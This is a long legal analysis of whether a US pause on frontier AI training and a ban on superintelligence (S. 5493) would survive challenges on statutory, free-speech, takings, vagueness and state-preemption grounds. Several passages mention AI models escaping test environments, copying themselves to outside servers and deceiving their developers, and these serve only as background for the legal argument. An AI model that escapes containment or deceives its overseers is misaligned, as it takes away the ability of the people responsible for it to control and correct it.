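The power to allocate comes closer to allowing a pause. In 1950 officials used it to forbid new buildings for entertainment, so that steel and other materials would go to defence. A president could try to reserve advanced chips for military work and leave developers with too few to train on. But the act lets a president control the civilian market only for scarce materials essential to defence, and its purpose is to increase production for defence rather than to suppress a product. If the reserved chips then went unused, a judge would have good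 reason to think the shortage was a pretext. The penalties are also light, at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

#### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

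A company needs no export licence to train a model in the United States with American staff, but the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Officials could slow some laboratories by requiring licences for their foreign researchers, though permanent residents are exempt. This would burden developers according to their staff's nationality, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

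Some legal scholars want Congress to provide better powers before an emergency. In the essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI now but quickly build the institutions and legal authorities they may need later, because this takes years and nobody knows what the most powerful systems will be able to do. After the escapes of summer 2026, their colleague Mackenzie Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a defined government response. Although these are not arguments for a ban, they support giving officials a specific stop power, such as the one in the Frontier Act, so that a president facing a dangerous model would not have to improvise with a sanctions law.

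### The major questions doctrine

Judges might reject a president's use of an old law to impose a pause, even if its wording could be read to allow one. Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given the Environmental Protection Agency authority to make the power industry shift from coal to gas and renewables. The agency had based its claim to that authority on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act, and projected that coal's share of electricity would fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent by 2030.

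The Supreme Court applied the doctrine again in the tariff case (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). Trump had taxed imports from nearly every country, relying on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation". On 20 February 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Roberts noted that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century. He refused to exempt emergency powers or foreign affairs from the doctrine, and suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

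Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes a sharp split among the six over the doctrine's role. The ruling is therefore weaker authority on emergencies than the 6–3 vote suggests.

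The president would have more support in the text of IEEPA for an AI pause than for the tariffs, because the act's list of powers includes "prohibit" but not taxation. But a general halt to domestic training would be just as unprecedented and would disrupt an industry that is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so Roberts's reasoning would count heavily against it. The president's best hope might be Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case and had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. A president would surely defend a pause on national security grounds, but would still need a statute whose words covered it. An order suspending one company's model would be easier to defend than a halt for everyone.

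An explicit statute avoids the problem. Judges use the major questions doctrine to decide whether Congress granted a power, and a statute like the Sanders–Casar bill would leave no doubt because Congress itself would ban superintelligence and pause training above a stated threshold. The doctrine could still apply if the new department later used a general phrase to claim a major power that Congress had not mentioned, such as rationing computer chips across the economy.

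### The power to dismiss a regulator

Congress has often had technical or politically sensitive industries regulated by commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on dismissals for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming misconduct or neglect, and she sued.

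The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* traces the reasoning to Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that officials who use that power must be "subject to removal by him", as quoted by Texas Standard.

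Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he allowed that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, do not exercise executive power. In a separate 5–4 ruling, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in her job while her case continued. An AI regulator could hardly use the same exception, because licensing companies, inspecting laboratories and ordering shutdowns are ordinary executive work.

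This ruling removes much of the force of the strongest objection to the Sanders–Casar bill's cabinet department, which was that a president could control it far more easily than an independent commission. He could now dismiss the commissioners too. A commission might still slow him down, because several members have to vote, a dissenter can publish objections, and replacements need the Senate's approval. But he could stop it from working by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum. If that happened during the pause, the commission might never issue the rules needed to lift it. A department with one secretary is less vulnerable to this, and voters can more easily see who is responsible for its decisions.

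After the ruling, it matters more which decisions Congress writes into the statute and which it leaves to officials. LawAI has published a model clause under which certain AI rules would take effect only after the commerce secretary determined that software could check compliance cheaply and accurately. LawAI concedes that a strongly deregulatory administration could delay that determination. Putting a commission in charge would no longer solve the problem, because the president could dismiss members who wanted to proceed. Unlike an official's discretion, a date or a fixed threshold in the statute would bind him, although he could still enforce the law weakly.

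Congress could also create a testing body for its own use. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The body could examine models that companies submitted, report dangerous results to Congress and publish its disagreements with the secretary. It could not grant licences or order a shutdown, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

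## Whether a ban would violate constitutional rights

A law within Congress's powers can still violate constitutional rights. AI companies would probably challenge S. 5493 mainly by arguing that training and publishing a model is free speech, that halting or destroying one takes their property, and that some of the bill's crimes are too vague to support a prison sentence. A judge can block a provision that restricts speech or is too vague to follow. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it seizes their property or regulates it severely enough to count as a taking. An owner who proves a taking normally gets only money, and the ban stays in force.

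### Whether training a model is speech

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of training data, the objectives it trains a model to follow and the guardrails that limit the model's answers. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court compared a social media company's decisions about which posts to show to a newspaper's editorial choices. A developer makes a similar choice when it designs one chatbot to be blunt and another to be gentle.

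*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) would also help the companies. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records that drug makers wanted for marketing to doctors, and argued that it was regulating a commodity. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and the companies would argue that training creates information from data. The government could reply that Vermont had singled out one message (marketing) and one group of speakers (drug makers), whereas a compute threshold applies regardless of what the data are about. Kennedy also accepted that a law aimed at commerce or conduct may incidentally burden speech.

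Appeals courts have considered whether computer code is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. The judges ruled 2–1 that programmers express ideas in source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned a law professor's encryption programs, the judges also ruled that source code is protected speech, but they said the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

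*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program, posted by the magazine *2600*, that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but still upheld an order to remove it, because the order was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs and not at any idea that a programmer might learn from it.

Training is further from ordinary speech than any of these cases, because the developer is running code on thousands of chips instead of showing it to someone. A court would probably treat it as conduct with an expressive element and apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of his message. Under the test, a law must be within the government's power and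 serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not restrict expression more than that interest requires. The Court has since explained that the restriction need not be the least restrictive option, as long as it doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

#### Applying the test to the pause

Preventing a loss of control over AI is clearly an important government interest. AI companies would argue that the danger is speculative, but judges often defer to Congress's predictions about national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices accepted that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so. They assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech.

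The sponsors' statements mostly support the claim that they are not trying to suppress ideas. In an interview published in the Los Angeles Times, Sanders asked whether people want a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control". His concern is about what a machine might do, and it would apply equally to a system that wrote nothing for the public.

The companies could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) in response. Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, with an exemption that left only a few large publishers paying. The tax did not depend on what the papers printed, but the Supreme Court still struck it down because a state that can single out the press for a special tax can threaten it. Computing is to a chatbot roughly what ink is to a newspaper, and nearly every model above 10^25 operations produces language. But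 the threshold would also apply to a weather or biology model of the same size, and Congress, unlike Minnesota, would have a safety reason for it. The government's argument seems better, though no court has ruled on a limit of this kind.

A halt to new training runs above the threshold would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge. The ban on fine-tuning is harder to defend. A novelist who spends $30 retraining a released model to imitate her own prose is doing something much more expressive than a company training a model across a whole data centre, and she adds almost nothing to the risk of superintelligence. A judge could decide that applying the pause to her burdens more speech than necessary, and leave the rest of it in force. Congress could avoid the problem by exempting fine-tuning that uses less than, say, a thousandth of the threshold.

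#### The list of precursor capabilities

A law that depends on what someone communicates must usually pass a much stricter test. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drafted to do so. The companies would argue that two of the bill's precursor capabilities, deceiving humans and helping people design weapons, depend on the content of a model's answers.

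The weapons rule has a good chance of surviving even the strict test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on settling disputes peacefully, and detailed help with a biological weapon is more dangerous than that. The deception rule would be harder to defend, because the Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects even a man's lies about having won the Medal of Honor. The government would have to persuade a judge that the rule covers only models that mislead their developers, not those that write fiction. Congress could make that much easier by writing this limit into the law.

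### Rulings on what AI systems produce

A separate dispute is whether the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with it for months. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 she let most of it proceed. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She thought they had relied too much on comparisons with other media without showing how their product resembled those media.

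Her ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the heading of her discussion includes the words "at this stage". She left room for the company to try again with more evidence. The Free Speech Center at MTSU reported that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The post on Goldman's blog describes this as odd, since the company was not the listener and apparently did not claim to be the publisher.

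The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), called Conway's approach "unduly narrow and dismissive" and wanted an appeals court to review it immediately, because the first rulings on a new technology tend to have lasting influence. The technology law clinic TLPC, at the University of Colorado, took the other side. It argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that the First Amendment should not cover that text, just as copyright does not.

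The comparison with copyright is imperfect because copyright rewards authors, so it makes sense to require a human one, while the First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not ask whether the foreign governments had any. Barthold uses the same right to receive ideas to argue for protecting AI output. This is a good argument against a law that stops people from using an existing chatbot, but it doesn't obviously give them a right to have a company build a more capable one, and they could keep using the models already on the market during the pause.

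The parties agreed to settle, so no appeals court resolved the dispute. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, from the University of Florida's business school, treats the status of AI output as unresolved. The law is clearer when people use AI to make their own statements. In 2025, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down a California law against deceptive election content, including videos made with AI.

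In August 2026 a court issued another order against technology companies, in a challenge to a California law that forbids social media companies to give minors addictive feeds. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state, reports that the court did not regard the features at issue as protected speech. If higher courts agree, governments will find it easier to regulate how a digital product works without regulating its content. That would help a government defend rules against AI systems modifying themselves or escaping from a test environment. But the order concerns feeds for children, so it only indirectly supports a ban on building a model for adults.

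### Releasing weights and publishing research

The companies' free-speech case is stronger when a developer wants to publish a finished model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so that anyone can download, study and change the model. The bill would require approval before deployment. If "deployment" includes posting weights online, an official would decide in advance whether someone may publish a file, much as in *Bernstein*.

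The government would point out that people don't read a model's 405 billion weights to learn what its developer thinks. *Bernstein* and *Junger* relied on the fact that programmers can read source code. Weights are more like compiled code, which a computer runs, and the *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether the First Amendment covers compiled code. Researchers could reply that they exchange weights to learn how models work, and that they describe their findings in papers. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court would probably follow *Corley*, treat the weights as partly speech, and uphold a restriction aimed at what the model can do.

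Even if the restriction itself is lawful, the approval process could still be unconstitutional. Courts distrust rules that let officials delay permission to speak indefinitely. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to justify a refusal before a judge. The Court is more lenient when a permit doesn't depend on content, but officials still need clear standards. The bill would be safer from a legal challenge if it gave the department a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to approve a release or go to court. Weights also differ from films because a judge who mistakenly allows the release of a dangerous file can't recall it.

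Research papers have the strongest protection. Published accounts of the bill describe limits on systems and don't mention a ban on articles, but the department might try to stop a scientist from publishing a cheap way to train a superintelligent model. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, written by the journalist Howard Morland from interviews and public sources. The Atomic Energy Act restricts such information even if a private person works it out alone. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly blocking it would only cause a delay.

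Six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped its case and the magazine published the article. No higher court reviewed Warren's order. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart had asked for proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A recipe for a weapon might meet that standard, but a general paper on better training methods would not. Even if the department blocked such a paper, the information could still come out, as it did in Warren's case, because other researchers often find the same method within months.

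### Whether a pause takes a company's property

Suppose the company in the earlier example is 45 days into its 90-day training run when the pause begins. It has spent about $216 million on computing, and its model is half trained. The government has not seized anything, so a court would weigh the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the rule's economic effect, its interference with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In that case, city officials had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station, and the Supreme Court ruled against the owner.

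The economic effect depends on what counts as the property. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after 32 months the company could recreate its half-finished model for $12 million, using about a nineteenth of the original computing. The old copy would have lost $204 million, or roughly 95 per cent of its replacement value. But if the company owns its 100,000 chips, and they cost $30,000 each, the chips are worth $3 billion when the pause begins. The loss on the model is then only about 6 per cent of the combined value of the chips and the model.

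The chips would also lose some value, but the company could still use them to run released models for customers or rent them to others. If the pause left more chips for rent and cut the price from $2 to $1.20 an hour, the owner would lose 40 per cent of the income, which is a serious loss but rarely enough for a taking. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickyards although one owner said his land had fallen in value from $800,000 to $60,000.

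On expectations, the company has a reasonable complaint about money it spent before September 2026, because no federal law required a licence and Trump disclaimed any plan for one in his June order. The government would quote the companies' own promises to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safety work. An investor who read those promises had some warning, and one who invested after Sanders and Casar introduced the bill had more. The third factor favours the government because the pause would apply to a whole industry to prevent public harm.

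#### The moratorium at Lake Tahoe

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the leading case on temporary bans. Runoff from construction around Lake Tahoe was feeding algae and clouding the water, so the agency stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that losing all use of their property during that time was automatically a taking. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court required payment when a permanent rule left land with no economic value.

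The Court rejected their argument 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that ownership extends over time, so a judge can't treat 32 months of it as a separate property that the government has taken entirely. Land regains its value when a moratorium ends. If every temporary halt required compensation, ordinary delays over building permits would too, and planners would either rush their work or not pause development at all. Stevens still left room for claims under the *Penn Central* factors, which these owners had chosen not to argue, and suggested that judges view moratoriums of more than a year with special scepticism.

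The AI pause could easily last as long as the one at Tahoe, since creating a department and writing ordinary rules might take two and a half to three and a half years. The companies would stress that a half-finished model, unlike a lakeside plot, might be worthless by the time the pause ended. They would also have a better case if no one had been working on the rules, because Stevens's reasoning depends on officials using the time to plan. A president who left the department unstaffed could make the government liable for compensation. But in *Lucas*, the Court warned owners of personal property that a new regulation might make their property worthless, so models and chips get less protection than land.

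### Bans on use, destruction and disclosure

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not deploy unreleased systems during the proposed pause. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) would weaken a takings claim by a company with a finished model ready to sell. Congress had banned the sale of eagle feathers, and officials applied the ban to Native American artefacts that traders had lawfully acquired before the ban. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. A developer that could keep its model but not sell access to it would be in much the same position.

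Seizing a model would be legally different from banning its development. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned an order that raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of goods, just as it must when it takes land. If the government confiscated a lawful model and let one of its laboratories use it, the owner would have a strong claim to the model's value, which could be billions of dollars.

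If officials destroyed a dangerous model without using it, the result would be less certain. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that was killing apple orchards. A model that had broken out of its test environment resembles an infected tree. But if a model had only scored too high on a test, the company that built it would argue that the model had done no harm and was lawful when built. Owners of bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, lost a similar claim for compensation after a 2018 rule required them to destroy or surrender the devices. An appeals court reasoned that an older law against machine guns had already limited the owners' rights. No older law bans precursor capabilities, so that reasoning wouldn't help the government here.

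Forfeiture for a crime is generally not a taking, but the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would limit the bill's forfeiture penalty. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveller whose only crime was failing to declare it. A company that lost a billion-dollar model over a minor breach of the pause could make the same argument, but one that deliberately built superintelligence would probably have a weak case.

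The department would also learn trade secrets, such as how a company selects its data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Pesticide makers had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data, and between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data they marked as secret. The Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. It allowed disclosure of data submitted after 1978, because companies then knew the rules and chose to seek a licence anyway.

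An AI developer that applied for a charter after the bill became law would usually be in the second position. Its secrets would be better protected if the government had promised confidentiality, as it may have done for models that companies volunteered for testing. Even for new applications, there are limits on the government's power to disclose secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. Congress could avoid most such claims by letting inspectors see the secrets and punishing anyone who leaks them.

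### Whether a defendant could know the law

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process includes fair notice. Courts strike down a criminal law as vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can choose whom to punish. Courts apply this standard most strictly when a law imposes prison time or affects speech, and S. 5493 could do both.

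Suppose an executive is responsible for the earlier model that beats the typical adult in 16 of 20 domains but the best specialists in only five. The text doesn't specify which group to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the model "exceeds" humans in most domains and whether she risks 20 years in prison. Stan gives the wording as most "domains or tasks", which adds a second way of counting. A model might do better than people at most individual tasks in an office but still do worse in most domains, because it fails at the hardest tasks in each.

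The government would answer that many crimes depend on judgements of degree. A driver has to estimate what a jury will call reckless, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade. The government would also say that a business can hire lawyers and experts, and that the executive can avoid all risk by staying well below the legal limit.

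*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows where that answer might fail. A federal law added years to the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court found the phrase unconstitutionally vague because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and then decide how much risk was enough. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished this from laws under which juries apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

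Under the superintelligence definition, a jury would have a real system to judge, which helps the government, but would have to compare it with an imaginary human. A judge could probably save the definition by interpreting it to require a demanding comparison, such as with the best specialists in the large majority of recognised fields. The Court similarly narrowed a vague fraud law to cover only bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling v. United States* (2010). The ban on systems able to destroy or disempower humanity has a clearer core meaning, though a violation would be hard to prove before a disaster. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. As in *Johnson*, the law doesn't state how much risk is too much, and a jury would have to estimate the risk that a trait might contribute to a machine nobody has built.

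#### What recklessness adds

The bill's recklessness requirement gives defendants some protection. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court recognised that requiring a guilty state of mind can make a law less vague.

Requiring recklessness wouldn't fully solve the executive's problem, because she knows all the facts, including every test score, but not whether they meet the definition of the crime. She could be reckless about a fact, for example by ignoring a warning that the model had copied itself to an outside server. But recklessness about whether 16 domains are "most" makes sense only once someone has settled how to count them. If Congress punished only people who knew they were breaking the law, this objection would largely disappear, but prosecutors would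 find it much harder to convict someone who avoided legal advice.

#### Numbers and advance rulings

A compute threshold gives far better notice of what is banned, because an executive can calculate the total before the run begins and a jury can check the calculation. A rule can settle remaining uncertainties, such as whether discarded experiments count. Any change to the threshold would also need a fixed effective date, so that nobody crosses it in the middle of a run because the secretary has just lowered it.

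Congress could let developers ask the department for an advance ruling on abilities that can't be quantified. Gun makers already send prototypes to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to find out whether it considers them machine guns. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court treated the chance to get an answer from officials as a point in a law's favour. A developer who relied on a favourable ruling would also have a defence if a later secretary disagreed. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court let a company argue that the government's regulations had misled it about what was illegal.

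The timing of S. 5493 weakens this remedy, because the prohibitions would apply before the new department opened. No one could issue a ruling for the first year or more, when developers would most need one. Congress could have an existing testing centre issue rulings in the meantime, or delay criminal penalties for the precursor list until rulings were available.

### Retroactive punishment and laws aimed at particular companies

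The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time. Prosecutors therefore could not charge a company for having trained a model in 2025. They could charge it for keeping the model after the ban took effect, since the bill would ban possessing a system with a precursor capability. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's seizure of liquor that a man had bought lawfully before the state banned possession, because he was breaking the law by keeping it. A grace period of a few months would remove the unfairness of making possession a crime before developers had time to test their models and delete the illegal ones.

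A bill of attainder is a law that singles out people and punishes them without a trial. The companies could quote the sponsors' release, published in the Orlando Advocate, about stopping "AI oligarchs" and not letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules. That language is evidence of hostility, but the bill names no company and would cover anyone who trained a large enough model. Courts also ask whether a law serves a purpose other than punishment. A federal appeals court rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024 even though Congress had named the app in the law. Companies occasionally win. In 2002 another appeals court struck down a New York law that barred one utility, Consolidated Edison, from charging customers for the costs of a nuclear plant's shutdown, because legislators had meant to punish it. An AI company would need similar evidence that Congress was punishing it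 for past conduct.

### Which provisions are most likely to fail

The list below ranks the ban's provisions from most to least vulnerable to constitutional challenge, on the assumption that courts would judge each one separately, as they usually try to do. If they did, they could strike down one provision without ending the ban.

1. The precursor list is the weakest part. "Could lead to" invites a vagueness challenge, and the rule on deception invites a free-speech challenge as well. A closed list of abilities, each with a published test, would fix most of this.
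2. Approval before releasing weights comes next, because it can operate as a licence to publish. Its chances depend on deadlines and standards that Congress could easily add. An attempt to use it against research papers would almost certainly fail unless the paper was close to a recipe for a weapon.
3. The criminal ban on superintelligence would probably survive as a whole, but prosecutors could lose cases near the boundary. A company that had announced that it was building superintelligence could hardly complain that it didn't understand the word.
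4. Destruction and forfeiture of existing models carry a large financial risk and little risk of a court striking down the ban. The bill would be vulnerable if the government used what it took or imposed a penalty far out of proportion to the offence.
5. The pause on training is fairly safe for the first year and less so after that, as *Penn Central* claims grow. Its ban on small-scale fine-tuning is the part most open to a free-speech challenge.
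6. Licensing and inspection of training runs above the compute threshold are the safest. The number gives clear notice, the rule applies whatever a model is meant to say, and a company that gets its licence keeps its property. This advantage would shrink if the secretary cut the threshold until it covered ordinary software projects.

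## Bans by US states, the European Union and treaty

A state could try to ban frontier training if Congress doesn't. State legislatures have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety, so unlike Congress, they don't need a specific power granted by the Constitution. A ban in California would matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But the Constitution limits how far a state can burden trade with other states, and federal law can override state law.

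### Whether a state could ban frontier training

Courts read the commerce clause as a limit on the states even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and may not burden interstate trade far more than its goals justify. A Californian halt on training above 10^25 operations would treat local and Texan companies alike, so it would pass the first test. The practical difficulty is that a company can train a model in a Texas data centre while its researchers direct the run from San Francisco. California could forbid this, since the researchers act inside the state, but they could move to Nevada.

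A state could go further and ban the sale of access to any model trained above the threshold, wherever it was trained. The closest precedent is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the cost fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it changes how businesses operate in other states, and the Court rejected the farmers' challenge 5–4.

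An AI case could be closer. Six justices kept the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which judges weigh a law's burden on trade against its local benefits. Five thought the farmers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. The farmers still lost, because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges had no way to compare money with the moral benefits of kinder farming. An AI company would claim much larger costs than a pig farmer, and would argue that the ban makes Californians little safer, since a dangerous model trained in Texas could harm them whether or not they can subscribe to it. The state could reply that closing a market of 39 million people makes such a model less profitable to build. After *Ross* the state probably has the better case, as long as it regulates only companies that do business there. It could not punish a Texas company that trains in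 Texas and sells nothing in California.

The other limit is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, and judges can infer preemption if a state law obstructs a federal one or if Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation. California had to justify its halt on nuclear plants by their cost because Congress had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety. Congress has not taken over the regulation of AI safety, so a state could give safety as its reason for a ban.

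### The executive order against state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 11 December, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 2025), which called for a national AI policy. In it, he directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund not needed for building networks.

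An executive order binds federal officials but can't cancel a state law. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right about the order itself, because the Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, but not a president's policy. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and *Ross* makes the constitutional argument harder to win. Withholding the broadband money could also be challenged, since Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants.

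In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. A policy statement doesn't have the force of law, so judges could disagree with it.

The administration has had more success with pressure than in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a milder one before any judge had ruled. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican's AI bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. It would only have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a bill to halt training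 would probably meet at least as much resistance.

### The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

Congress, unlike the president, can preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would do so for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 121 of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar state and local governments from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. The clause would void a state pause on training, even one passed before the federal law.

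The draft exempts laws of general application, lawsuits under state common law, and rules about what happens once a model is deployed, so a state might try to rewrite its training ban as a ban on sales. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that this would work, citing *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down another California pig law, a ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which the federal meat-inspection law forbade states to do. California won in *Ross* and lost in *Harris* mainly because only the *Harris* case involved a federal law with a preemption clause. Section 121 would put a state's ban on AI sales in the same position as the law struck down in *Harris*.

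#### Why Bullock calls the draft net-negative

Bullock considers the federal half of the draft the best framework for frontier safety publicly proposed so far. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to write rules. Licensed outside auditors would examine the largest developers. Illinois already has a law requiring audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, and no state agency has clear power to set standards for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being lenient. The draft would also start building the federal expertise that he and Winter want in place before an emergency.

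He still concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would apply it. He expects them to judge a law by its effect instead of its wording. If they do, the clause would cancel much more than the three state laws on frontier safety. It would almost certainly cancel a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might cancel state laws on chatbots for children.

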